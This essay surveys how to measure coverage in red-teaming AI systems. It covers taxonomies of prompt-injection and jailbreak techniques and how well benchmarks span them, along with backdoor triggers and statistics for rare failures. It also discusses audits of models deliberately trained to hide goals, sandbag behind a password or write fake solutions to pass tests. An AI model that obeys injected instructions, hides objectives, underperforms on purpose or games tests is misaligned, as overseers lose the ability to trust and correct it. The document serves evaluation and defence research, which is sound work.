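In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (May 2026) built a much finer list from published research and used it to check what benchmarks include. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every attack mentioned in 932 papers from a public database of research on attacks against language models. This gave 6,366 mentions, which they merged into 2,521 groups. They dropped 161 groups that were not attacks or were outside the study's scope, and sorted the rest into a taxonomy of 507 types. The papers contained examples of 401 types. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

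They then arranged the 507 types in a matrix. Its four rows are the attacker's targets, based on STRIDE, an established scheme for classifying security threats. Its six columns are the defences that an attack gets past. An encoded request, for example, gets past filters that read the user's input, so it belongs in the obfuscation column.

The table shows how many attack types each cell contains and which of the three main benchmarks test it. H stands for HarmBench, a collection of 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods. I stands for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo.

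| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked actions and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together fill at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 if we leave out the two cells where HarmBench has only a few methods. Three other jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, add no new cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells, and HarmBench doesn't overlap with either, although Iyer and colleagues say that none of the three overlap.

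One of those two cells looks like a mistake. The matrix lists no attack type that steals information through indirect injection, yet both agent benchmarks test such attacks. The researchers used different procedures to place attack types and benchmarks in the matrix, and they probably classified the papers' data-stealing injections under hijacked tools.

None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service. One published attack made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly. A test that checks only the answer would miss this, so a benchmark for such attacks would also have to record cost and response time. The benchmarks also leave out attacks on a model's internals. Many of these need access to the weights, so this gap matters more for open models than for hosted ones.

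### How reliable is the audit?

A language model sorted 95% of the attack groups, so the accuracy of the matrix depends on how well it sorted them. People checked 200 of its classifications and judged 92% correct. Two people independently labelled 115 cases and chose the same cell for 86% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 re-sorted the same 200 attacks, and its choice matched the original row in 94.5% of cases but the exact cell in 80.5%. In a separate check on extraction, Gemini found 76 of 85 attacks and invented none.

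The individual counts are rough, because there was disagreement over the exact cell in one case out of five. The errors probably don't affect the main result, because the researchers placed the six benchmarks themselves by reading their documentation, and none was designed to measure disruption.

The 932 papers are also only a sample. When the researchers checked their collection against an independent survey, it contained 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers the survey cited. The techniques in the other 18 were still all in the taxonomy, because papers in the collection had cited them.

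Much of the work was merging different names for the same attack. The jailbreak method GCG, for example, appears under 29 names across 376 papers, so a team that counted names could claim to have tried 29 attacks after running one. Some categories are also too broad to show how many attacks a benchmark covers. Altered images count as one type but include 126 different attacks, so a benchmark with one of them gets the same credit as a benchmark with all of them.

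The matrix covers only attacks on a finished model. Gemini also found 414 types of attack that take place during training, including backdoors, but Iyer and colleagues left these out. A benchmark could therefore fill all 24 cells without testing for backdoors.

### What studies of LLM agents leave out

All six benchmarks in the audit date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones test more kinds of attack. Baek and colleagues' September 2026 review covers 11 agent benchmarks. One tests memory poisoning and backdoors in an agent's planning, another tests groups of agents, and a third tests attacks spread over long sessions. Some of the 11 would probably fill cells in the matrix that the six leave empty.

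The review labels each attack by the part of the agent it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the arrangement of agents on which researchers tested it. Baek and colleagues compiled 32 families of threats from 66 papers, then used their 22 studies with public files to see which families researchers had tested.

Most of these studies deal with prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning or attacks through tools. Less attention goes to attacks that persist across sessions or exploit human supervisors or weaknesses in how an organisation oversees its agents. Sixteen of the 22 studies test a single agent, and only seven test a defence. Baek and colleagues rightly limit these conclusions to their sample, since studies with public files exclude tests that companies keep private.

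Labels can also make coverage look broader than it is. Suppose a study tests poisoned tools on a single agent and forged messages in a group of agents. It gets all four labels, one for each attack and one for each setting, but it has tested only two of the four combinations. It hasn't tested poisoned tools in a group or forged messages on a single agent. Baek and colleagues warn that the labels they give a study do not mean it tested every combination.

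### PIAtlas and AutoPI

Counting successful attack types requires a list specific enough to tell one injection from another. Damianakis and Psounis wrote one called PIAtlas, which classifies injections only by how the attacker constructs the text, not by how the text reaches the agent, what the attacker wants or how the attacker found the text. An error message that carries a false instruction is therefore the same type whether it appears in an email or on a web page.

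Each of its six classes corresponds to something a model has to determine before acting on a text, such as who wrote it or whether there is a good reason to comply.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Presenting the attacker's goal as part of the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| The apparent source | Imitating a message from the system | 5 | 14 |
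| How easy the text is to inspect | Encoding it or switching language | 8 | 29 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority or urgency | 7 | 32 |
| The situation | Framing the request as fiction | 4 | 13 |
| The form of the response | Dictating how the answer should begin | 3 | 18 |

Damianakis and Psounis also labelled thousands of attacks from 20 public datasets. A typical attack combined three techniques from two classes. Common agent benchmarks covered only two to four of the six classes. False sources, obfuscation and social pressure were more common in attacks on a live defence in one public contest than in curated datasets.

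AutoPI uses PIAtlas to plan its attacks. In each scenario, it first tries AgentDojo's fixed injection, known as the seed. Then, for each sub-technique, a language model reads the definition and writes a short injection of that kind, adapted to the user's task and the attacker's goal. AutoPI runs the agent with the injection, and AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's goal was reached.

If the whole sweep fails, AutoPI refines the failed injections. A language model diagnoses each failure from the record of the run, and the writing model uses the diagnosis to produce up to three new versions of the injection in the same style. A scenario can therefore take up to 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts, though AutoPI stops at the first success.

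Damianakis and Psounis then had Claude Opus 5.5 label the successful injections from every attacker. It saw only the text, without the attacker's name or the intended sub-technique. A technique counts as covered if it appears in at least one successful injection:

Technique coverage = techniques found in a successful injection / all techniques on the list

A count of attempted techniques can overstate coverage. According to the labels, only 73% of the injections that succeeded during the sweep contained the sub-technique AutoPI had instructed the writing model to use. The list of 132 attempts therefore partly records which sub-techniques were requested, rather than which were used.

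The table compares the attackers on Qwen3.6-35B, including PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, which both prepare in advance.

| Attacker | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Sub-techniques that worked, of 132 | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection | 5 | 5 | 10.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 26 | 54 | 24.4% |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, refining only the seed | 20 | 35 | 68.2% |
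| PIMiner | 22 | 48 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 | 38 | 84.1% |

Coverage and ASR were measured under different limits. The ASR comparison capped each attacker's computing power, which allowed Climbing the Hill 41 attempts per scenario and PIMiner 32. Their coverage figures come from a longer test with 100 attempts, in which Climbing the Hill broke 87.4% of scenarios and PIMiner broke 65.4%. The extra attempts gave them an advantage on coverage, but AutoPI still covered more techniques.

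AutoPI's own strategies allow a cleaner comparison. With 529 attempts per scenario, refining the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios and covered 20 techniques, while the sweep with refinement broke 42.9% and covered 31. Refining the seed stays close to an injection that already works well, and 99% of its successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques. Climbing the Hill was similarly narrow, with a claim of authority in more than 99% of its successes. Zorz reports that the collections of working attacks from PISmith and RL-Hammer stopped gaining much variety early in training.

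Splitting the text into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion never worked in AutoPI's sweep or refinement, but all three worked for another attacker. All 34 techniques therefore succeeded against Qwen at least once. A technique's absence from one attacker's results may reflect that attacker's limits more than the target's strength.

Coverage is much less informative when the target rarely fails. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, each adaptive attacker succeeded in only four to six scenarios. AutoPI covered five classes and the others covered one to four. Damianakis and Psounis report this as 25% to 400% higher coverage for AutoPI, but the difference rests on only a few successes.

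### ASPIRE and distinct vulnerabilities

AutoPI's scenarios specify the attacker's goal and the place where the injection will go. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a system that searches for these too. ASPIRE studies the agent's tools and builds a map of possible routes from outside content to harmful actions, such as from a calendar entry to an email the agent sends. Each test combines a consequence C, an injection method M and an environment E:

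z = (C, M, E)

ASPIRE then writes an ordinary user request that will make the agent read the injected text. One part of the system explores untested combinations, and another repeats and extends attacks that have worked. The map marks each combination as confirmed, partial, failed or untested, so a developer can see what ASPIRE tried and what succeeded. An attack counts only if fixed rules confirm the harmful result and the record of the run links that result to the injection.

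According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version that only extended known attacks succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The first version looks better by attack success rate (ASR), although it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. These rates can't be compared with AutoPI's, because they are the share of tests that succeeded and AutoPI's are the share of scenarios broken.

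The two measures can also rank defences differently. Of three defences tested with ASPIRE, PIGuard lowered ASR the most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

The count of 81 may be inflated, because a method that causes the same harm through email and through a calendar counts as two vulnerabilities, even though one repair might fix both. ASPIRE also generates its own list of candidate consequences and methods for each agent, so the list can differ between agents. Its counts are therefore better for comparing two searches of the same agent than for comparing two agents.

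### Circularity and sample size

AutoPI builds its attacks from the PIAtlas taxonomy, and its coverage is then measured by the PIAtlas techniques it finds. The same two researchers created both, and they have not run AutoPI with another taxonomy. An attacker built from a different taxonomy might appear to have broader coverage when scored against its own taxonomy.

Damianakis and Psounis tested for this circularity by measuring variety without the taxonomy. They masked the attacker's goals in the successful injections and compared the injections' embeddings. With one embedding model, the average distance between injections was 0.47 for AutoPI and 0.45 for PIMiner. With another, PIMiner's was larger. AutoPI's was larger with both models only in the scenarios that AgentDojo's seed could not break. These results give some support to AutoPI's lead, but the lead depends partly on the choice of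 taxonomy.

The number of successes matters too, since an attacker with 600 has more chances to use a rare technique than one with 100. To correct for this, the researchers drew random samples of the same size from each attacker's successes and averaged the number of techniques found. If an attacker has N successes and technique j appears in nⱼ of them, the average for samples of size k is:

Coverage@k = Σⱼ [ 1 − C(N − nⱼ, k) / C(N, k) ]

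C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that a sample misses technique j. In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's sweep and refinement covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from 9 techniques to 2.5, which suggests that much of the original lead came from techniques that rarely worked.

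This correction is biased in the other direction. Injections from AutoPI's sweep have about two sub-technique labels each, while those from the other attackers have five or six, so a small sample favours the other attackers. A successful injection also counts towards coverage of every technique it contains, even those that made no difference. Testers would have to remove the techniques one at a time and rerun the attack to find out which ones mattered.

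### Labelling errors

Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each text, and a label counted if at least two of them assigned it. The average overlap between the calls' technique labels was 0.90, where 1 means identical sets. In an earlier check on 64 texts, a single call found 87% of the correct sub-technique labels, and 89% of the sub-technique labels it assigned were correct. These figures may be slightly too high, because a person reviewed only the labels on which trial runs had disagreed, so any mistake that all the runs made would have gone unnoticed.

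Coverage is unusually sensitive to false labels because a technique counts as covered if it appears just once. If the labelling procedure wrongly assigns a certain technique to 0.2% of texts, the chance of at least one such error across 400 successful injections is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰, or about 55%. Techniques that appear only once or twice therefore need checking by hand. For Haiku 5.5, where successes were few, Damianakis and Psounis required all three calls to agree.

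Anthropic's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's from the count. The true coverage of both papers may be slightly higher than the table shows.

### Categories that are arbitrary or unequal

The size of the categories can change a coverage figure more than any of these errors. With the same set of attacks, PIMiner covered all 6 classes in PIAtlas, but only 65% of the techniques and 36% of the sub-techniques. AgentDojo's single fixed injection covers half of the classes. A claim of 100% coverage therefore means little unless the researchers also say how broad their categories are.

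Some evidence suggests that the divisions in PIAtlas are not arbitrary. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped attacks by their embeddings alone, agreement between the groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. However, they had to instruct the embedding model to focus on how a text was built, and they describe the six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. The list will also grow, so an attacker's coverage could fall even if neither the attacker nor the target changes.

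Categories also differ in importance. A general formula gives each cell c a weight:

Weighted coverage = Σ w(c) · t(c) / Σ w(c)

Here t(c) is 1 if a benchmark tests the cell and 0 if it doesn't. In the audit by Iyer and colleagues, equal weights give 25% coverage. Weighting each cell by its number of known attack types gives about 80%, because the benchmarks test the areas that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure, arguing that a cell may have few known attacks only because nobody has looked for more.

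Their argument against the 80% is sound, but equal weights are also a choice, and an odd one for any particular product because the harms that matter most depend on how it is used. A company that pays for every token its agent produces has good reason to worry about service disruption, while a user who runs a model at home may care much more about stolen files. Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing each cell's result, with the number of attempts and successes, so that readers can apply their own weights.

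### Coverage for policies

The audit and the September review deal only with language models, so neither includes a list for game-playing or robot policies. A comparable measure could count the situations in which testers attacked a policy, or the kinds of opponent it faced.

Testers can count the states visited in a small environment. But Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so they would have to group positions by features, such as whether the board contains a large ring of stones. The measure's usefulness would depend on which features they chose, because millions of ordinary games could visit many different positions but very few with such a ring.

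A coverage measure could also weight states, since a mistake matters more in some than in others. One possible weight is the gap between the probabilities of a policy's most and least preferred actions, which Lin, Hong and colleagues used to decide when to attack Atari agents. But this gap is computed from the policy under test, whose estimate of the stakes can be wrong. For example, KataGo's predicted chance of winning often stayed high until just before it lost its ring of stones.

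Counting opponents can overstate coverage, as can counting names for GCG. KataGo trained against eight adversaries during its repair, yet a new one could still beat it when KataGo's search was limited. Eight opponents with similar strategies may add little more coverage than one. Grouping them by how they win would be more informative. The published attacks on KataGo include at least three groups: getting it to pass too early, capturing a ring of its stones, and exploiting the stones it gives away. A developer could test every new version against all three and report which still work.

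### Coverage for backdoors

For backdoors, the share of backdoor types that a detector catches is a more useful measure than the attack success rate, because researchers who plant a backdoor usually get it to work.

A table could classify backdoors by trigger type and point of insertion. Trigger types include a fixed phrase, a patch of pixels, an ordinary situation and a sequence of events. An attacker can insert the backdoor through training data, rewards, a simulator, the finished weights or an agent's memory. TrojDRL's pixel patch, planted through observations and rewards, would fill one cell, and the sleeper agent that responded to the year 2024 would fill another.

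Parts of such a list already exist. One of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues examined separates agent backdoors by whether the trigger appears in the user's request, in something the agent observes during the task or in the agent's own reasoning. TrojAI's rounds also used different triggers and environments, so a detector's results across them give a rough picture of what it can catch.

Yan and colleagues came closer to a full grid by testing their detectors on several combinations of dataset and trigger. They also found that training intensity can hide a backdoor from a detector. A grid with only trigger types and insertion points would miss that weakness, so it also needs a dimension for training intensity.

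## What does it show when an attack campaign finds nothing?

When a campaign tries every attack type on its list and none succeeds, how much that proves depends mainly on how the testers chose their inputs. Random tests put an upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn in the same way, but not for inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately.

### What 300 clean trials rule out

Suppose testers draw 300 inputs at random, run the target independently on each and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the limit for n trials:

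Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials the limit is just under 1%. That is weak reassurance for a popular product, since a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Bringing the limit down to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, so 300 attempts at one scenario give a limit for that scenario alone. If the success check detects only half of the real failures, the limit doubles to about 2%.

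An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. Suppose one email in 10,000 would hijack an assistant. A random sample of 300 emails would contain none of these about 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds one can send it to every user. Similarly, ordinary games of Go rarely expose KataGo's weakness to large rings of stones, but an adversarial policy steers nearly every game towards such a ring.

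The formula also doesn't apply to a campaign of adaptive attacks, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. If such a campaign fails, the target may be robust or the attackers may be weak.

### Using weaker agents to find rare failures

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that finding a rare failure can take more episodes than training the agent. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. A typical one fell once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than training had taken, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

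Each episode began from a random starting condition, which was the position of the humanoid's joints or, in a second task, the shape of a racetrack. The finished agent failed too rarely for the researchers to learn from it which starting conditions were dangerous, but earlier versions had failed much more often. The researchers used existing records of those failures to train a network to predict failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

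The predictor can also help estimate how often the agent fails in normal use. Guided tests contain too many dangerous starting conditions, so each failure needs a weight:

Estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [ P(xₜ) / Q(xₜ) ] · cₜ

Here P(xₜ) is how often starting condition xₜ normally occurs, Q(xₜ) is how often the testers choose it, and cₜ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. If the testers choose a track 50 times as often as it normally occurs, a crash on that track counts as one fiftieth of a crash.

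| Task | Random episodes | Guided episodes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians across five agents, so the savings are not exact ratios of the other columns. Estimating a rate saves less than finding one failure because the tests have to include every common kind of failure. For the humanoid, the search fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

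Clean results can also hide differences between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing picked a version that was more than three times as robust as the one random testing would have chosen.

A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that made the agent fail during training. This often worked, but one humanoid no longer failed under any of those conditions and still fell when started from others. A developer who reruns only old attacks could likewise miss failures that remain.

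The method depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. A backdoor added at the end of training would not affect those earlier failures. If the predictor assigns a low risk to a dangerous starting condition, the tests will rarely include it and the estimated failure rate will probably be too low. Uesato and colleagues used only starting conditions from the training distribution, but an opponent in a shared environment can create situations outside it.

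Researchers have adapted rare-failure methods to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a harm probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Each estimate covers one query, so it doesn't show how many other queries are dangerous.

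*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates risk across many prompts instead. Its system, RareTrap, looks for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. It keeps the prompts with the worst results, generates variations of them and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, the final threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. RareTrap can produce an estimate from as few as 200 model runs.

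This works because the length of an answer shows whether the search is getting closer. A check that records only whether an agent forwarded private mail doesn't show this. RareTrap also draws its prompts from an artificial distribution, built from the embeddings of another language model, and the estimated probabilities vary substantially with that choice. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer these probabilities for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

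### Estimating what remains undiscovered

A campaign's own findings can help show how much it has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied a method from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer bombards other software with generated inputs and watches for crashes. Ecologists who catch many species only once can expect to find more. The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise:

Chance that the next input reveals something new ≈ f₁ / n

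Suppose testers draw n = 2,000 prompt injections from a fixed generator and find 12 distinct flaws, of which four appeared exactly once (f₁ = 4) and two appeared exactly twice (f₂ = 2). The chance that the next injection reveals a new flaw is about f₁/n = 4/2,000, or 0.2%. A related formula, f₁²/(2f₂), gives an estimate of about four undiscovered flaws.

If the campaign has found no flaws, f₁ is zero and the estimate is useless. Böhme instead counts something more common, such as the different paths that inputs take through a program. In one test, the fuzzer AFL ran 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours, and 447 paths appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate fell to about 0.8 in a million.

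AFL had found no crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash, because a first crash would count as new behaviour. If the inputs were independent, the 3/n rule would give a much lower limit after 12 hours, about 5 in 100 million. But the Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows how quickly the campaign is still finding new behaviour.

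The estimated total can be wrong. Böhme's figures after one day imply that AFL could reach about 5,200 paths, but it had found 5,392 after a week. Nobody can work out how many paths are reachable in a real program, so *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking how reliable such estimators are.

These estimates hold only for inputs that the same fuzzer could generate, and they work best if it keeps drawing them in the same way. AFL changes how it draws inputs as it runs, because it builds on those that reach new paths. Ten minutes into the campaign, Böhme's method predicted that AFL would cover 72% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it covered 83%. An adaptive attacker who discovers a new strategy could cause a similar jump. An attacker stuck on one trick keeps finding the same flaw, so f₁ stays low and the estimate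 looks reassuring even though other tricks remain untested.

### Forecasting from test samples

A language model may give a harmful answer to a query only once in 10,000 tries. If testers sample one answer, they will almost certainly judge the query safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. It then forecasts the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the same theory to fuzzing.

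Let Q(n) be roughly the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple pattern:

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−β)

The constants C and β are estimated from the ten most dangerous test queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries works one time in a million and the worst of 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The left-hand side, which is the negative natural log of this probability, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 queries, so the worst of those should work about 1.7% of the time.

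The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured how likely Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Counting only one specific answer probably understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key word, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

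The forecasts assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption. A backdoor could break it too, because queries without the trigger may not reveal the danger.

Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search for failures can miss them by looking in the wrong place, or find ones too rare to matter in practice. The second objection makes sense for accidental failures but not for attacks, since an attacker can repeat a rare input as often as necessary.

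### Auditing models with planted flaws

Another way to interpret a clean result is to test whether the same testers can find a planted flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the aim of exploiting its reward. Four teams then audited the model without being told the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If each had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%.

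*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added models that did not sandbag, to make false alarms possible. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test to hide an ability. A red team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

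The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

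Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. A developer who only wants an accurate test score may not need that proof, because the training removes the sandbagging.

AuditBench uses an AI agent instead of human auditors, so the audit can be repeated many times. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, being secretly loyal to Russia's interests or favouring one company's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

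The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

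The agent's success rate varied widely with how a behaviour was planted and how the model was then trained not to confess it. With the best tool, the agent found 86.6% of behaviours that were planted through documents and followed by the weaker training against confession. When behaviours were planted through example conversations and followed by the stronger training, it found an average of 22.2% across all tools. The agent also did not always use the evidence its tools found. In one model that wrote fake solutions to pass programming tests, a tool found internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions.

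These rates affect how much a clean audit proves. If π is the chance of a hidden flaw before the audit, h is the share of such flaws the auditor finds, and the auditor raises no false alarms, then:

Chance of a flaw after a clean audit = π(1 − h) / [ π(1 − h) + 1 − π ]

If the chance of a flaw before the audit (π) is 50%, finding nothing lowers it to about 12% when the chance of detecting an existing flaw (h) is 86.6%, but only to 44% when h is 22.2%. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually doesn't know which value of h is closer to their audit's real detection rate.

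### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave unusually clear signs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the original models. Even on unrelated text, the differences revealed what the additional training had been about. A flaw that arises naturally would probably leave weaker and more scattered signs, because ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and aims. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

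*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers on 16 programs and showed that they found planted bugs faster than natural ones. The planted bugs still helped show the strengths and weaknesses of different fuzzers. AuditBench may likewise be better for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural flaws an auditor would catch.

The auditors also know there is something to find, and a researcher can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of. But planted flaws are not always easier to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, which may have made the models harder to catch than one that reasons openly about how to cheat on a test.

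Audits of reinforcement learning policies are less developed. UK AISI's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes planting policies that misbehave only after a certain number of steps or a certain amount of reward. UK AISI knows of no earlier work on this question. Short test episodes would miss such a policy, however many the testers ran.

### Certificates for policies

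A formal certificate gives a guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has tried. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) obtains one by adding random noise to everything the policy observes. A small perturbation is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can change the policy's results only by a limited amount.

Let F(x) be the chance that the noisy policy earns a total reward of x or less when nobody is attacking it. Under an attack of size B, that chance is at most:

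Φ( Φ⁻¹(F(x)) + B/σ )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. B measures size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the observations.

Suppose the noisy policy scores above 100 in 95% of games. If B is half of σ, the policy is guaranteed to score above 100 in at least 87% of games under attack. If B is three times σ, the guarantee drops to 9%. Testers estimate F by playing many games, so they must also allow for sampling error.

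*CROP* (2021) certifies a lower limit on the average reward, on a chosen percentile of the reward such as the median, or on the reward in any single episode. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides certificates that cover changes to either the policy's observations or its actions.

The limits are often very small. In the Atari experiments by Huang and colleagues, the tiny perturbation that often halved scores has a size of about 0.17 in one step and 5.3 over 1,000 steps. If B covers the whole episode, keeping B at half of σ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 11, which would hide a picture whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. More noise strengthens the guarantee but makes the policy play worse, and the guarantee applies only to the noisy version of the policy.

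These certificates also give little assurance against adversarial policies. An opponent can follow the rules of the game and still change the victim's observations by far more than a certificate usually allows, for example by lying down in a robot contest or building a ring of stones in Go.
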